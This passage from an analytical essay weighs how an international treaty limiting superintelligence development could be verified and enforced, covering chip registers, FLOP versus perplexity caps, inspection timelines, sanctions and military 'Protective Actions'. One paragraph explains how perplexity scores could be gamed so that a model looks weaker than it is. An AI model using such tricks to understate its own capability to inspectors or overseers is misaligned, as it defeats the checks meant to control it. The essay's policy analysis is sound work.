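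These techniques ease the trade-off between transparency and security at declared sites, but they help much less at undeclared ones. To find hidden chips, inspectors have to enter buildings that may hold something else, such as a weapons laboratory. This problem made the United States retreat from "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections, and better computers don't solve it. The registers create a smaller risk, because an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers accepted this risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

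### Limiting FLOP or limiting perplexity

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training FLOP instead, because engineers can calculate it in advance and inspectors can compare the figure with the number of chips.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

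Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity would reflect improvements from better training methods.

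Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It can make a model much better at, say, writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep improving its model that way.

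Gaming the measure would take little skill. A developer who wanted a model to look weaker could halve every probability it gives and spread the other half evenly over its whole vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The model's perplexity would nearly double, and anyone who knew the trick could quickly reverse it. Inspectors could check for this trick, but they would need access to the model.

Altman and Brockman made their proposal to companies, and using it in a treaty would add difficulties. Inspectors can measure a model's perplexity only once the model exists, when a dangerous one may already have been copied, and only if someone shows it to them. A perplexity limit could therefore supplement a FLOP cap by catching models that turned out more capable than their training compute suggested, but it would not detect hidden chips.

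### Whether a penalty could come in time

MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council may then order an inspection, with access within another 24 hours. Inspectors might therefore arrive about six days after the complaint, but 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the FLOP limit in 2.3 days.

Passing the limit would not by itself give the cheater a decisive lead, since companies have been training larger models for years. If a dangerous system took 10^27 FLOP to train, 10,000 hidden chips would need more than six years and 100,000 would need about 231 days. Other states could act in that time if they found the project early. They would have much less time if the cheater only had to improve a copy of an existing leading model. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only detection and does not estimate how long a response would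 take.

Sanctions work slowly, and a government that expects to win an AI race may think them worth enduring. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Only treaty members could buy AI chips and the machines that make them, which would give countries a strong reason to join and stay. But denying a country chips would do little to stop a project already under way, because AI chips work for several years and China increasingly makes its own.

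The draft therefore allows "Protective Actions". A state with credible evidence of a banned project may sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try measures such as sanctions first, and it must stop once the danger is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They want the threat written down because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because written rules make Protective Actions harder to abuse.

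An air strike can stop a training run, but it can't recall a finished model whose weights are already stored elsewhere. The strike's legal basis could also be challenged. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A state that never joined the treaty would not have agreed to such a strike.

The threat of an air strike is least believable against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The Executive Council can't find either country guilty without that country's own vote, so one nuclear power would have to decide alone whether to attack the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing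 their licences. They could also keep important chips in third countries, which could confiscate them. A shut-off switch would act quickly, but it would also let a rival cripple much of a country's economy. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

States outside the treaty would limit how long it could last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect nearly every state to join once those two do, partly to keep access to chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its registered chips. No earlier treaty seems to have demanded so much of a departing member, and a government leaving to race ahead on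 AI would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Objections to the powers a treaty would create

The political objection to MIRI's plan is that no government would sign it. Scher and colleagues agree that governments lack the will today, but think it would appear if leaders understood the danger. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as joint declarations, communication channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles one of these. But the later steps differ in kind, and a government could take the early ones for years without getting any closer to the later ones.

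Other critics would fear the treaty more if it worked, because governments would monitor where AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. People could go to prison for research that is legal now. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They accept that an authoritarian government could misuse such powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would also keep the restrictions narrow and have several governments share the authority.

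This reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would be accepting a definite increase in power over researchers to guard against a danger that may never arrive. Baker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving small projects alone. They also decline to recommend developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could abuse them.

Restrictions on research would also be hard to enforce fairly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without being detected. The draft covers all research that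 could lead to superintelligence. Officials would have to decide which work that includes, and the researchers who know most about it would have reasons to argue that theirs doesn't qualify.

Some critics think MIRI's plan is too lenient because it leaves data centres full of chips in place. A government that abandoned the treaty could start training at once, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they think inspectors can tell running an old model from training a new one, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI if the chips were gone.

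That choice is safe only if old models are harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much. Models have become far better at AI research since then. Scher and colleagues say a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if the models that exist when it takes effect could do much of that research themselves. Inspectors would then need to know what every large group of chips was computing, which is far more intrusive than checking only whether the chips were training a model.
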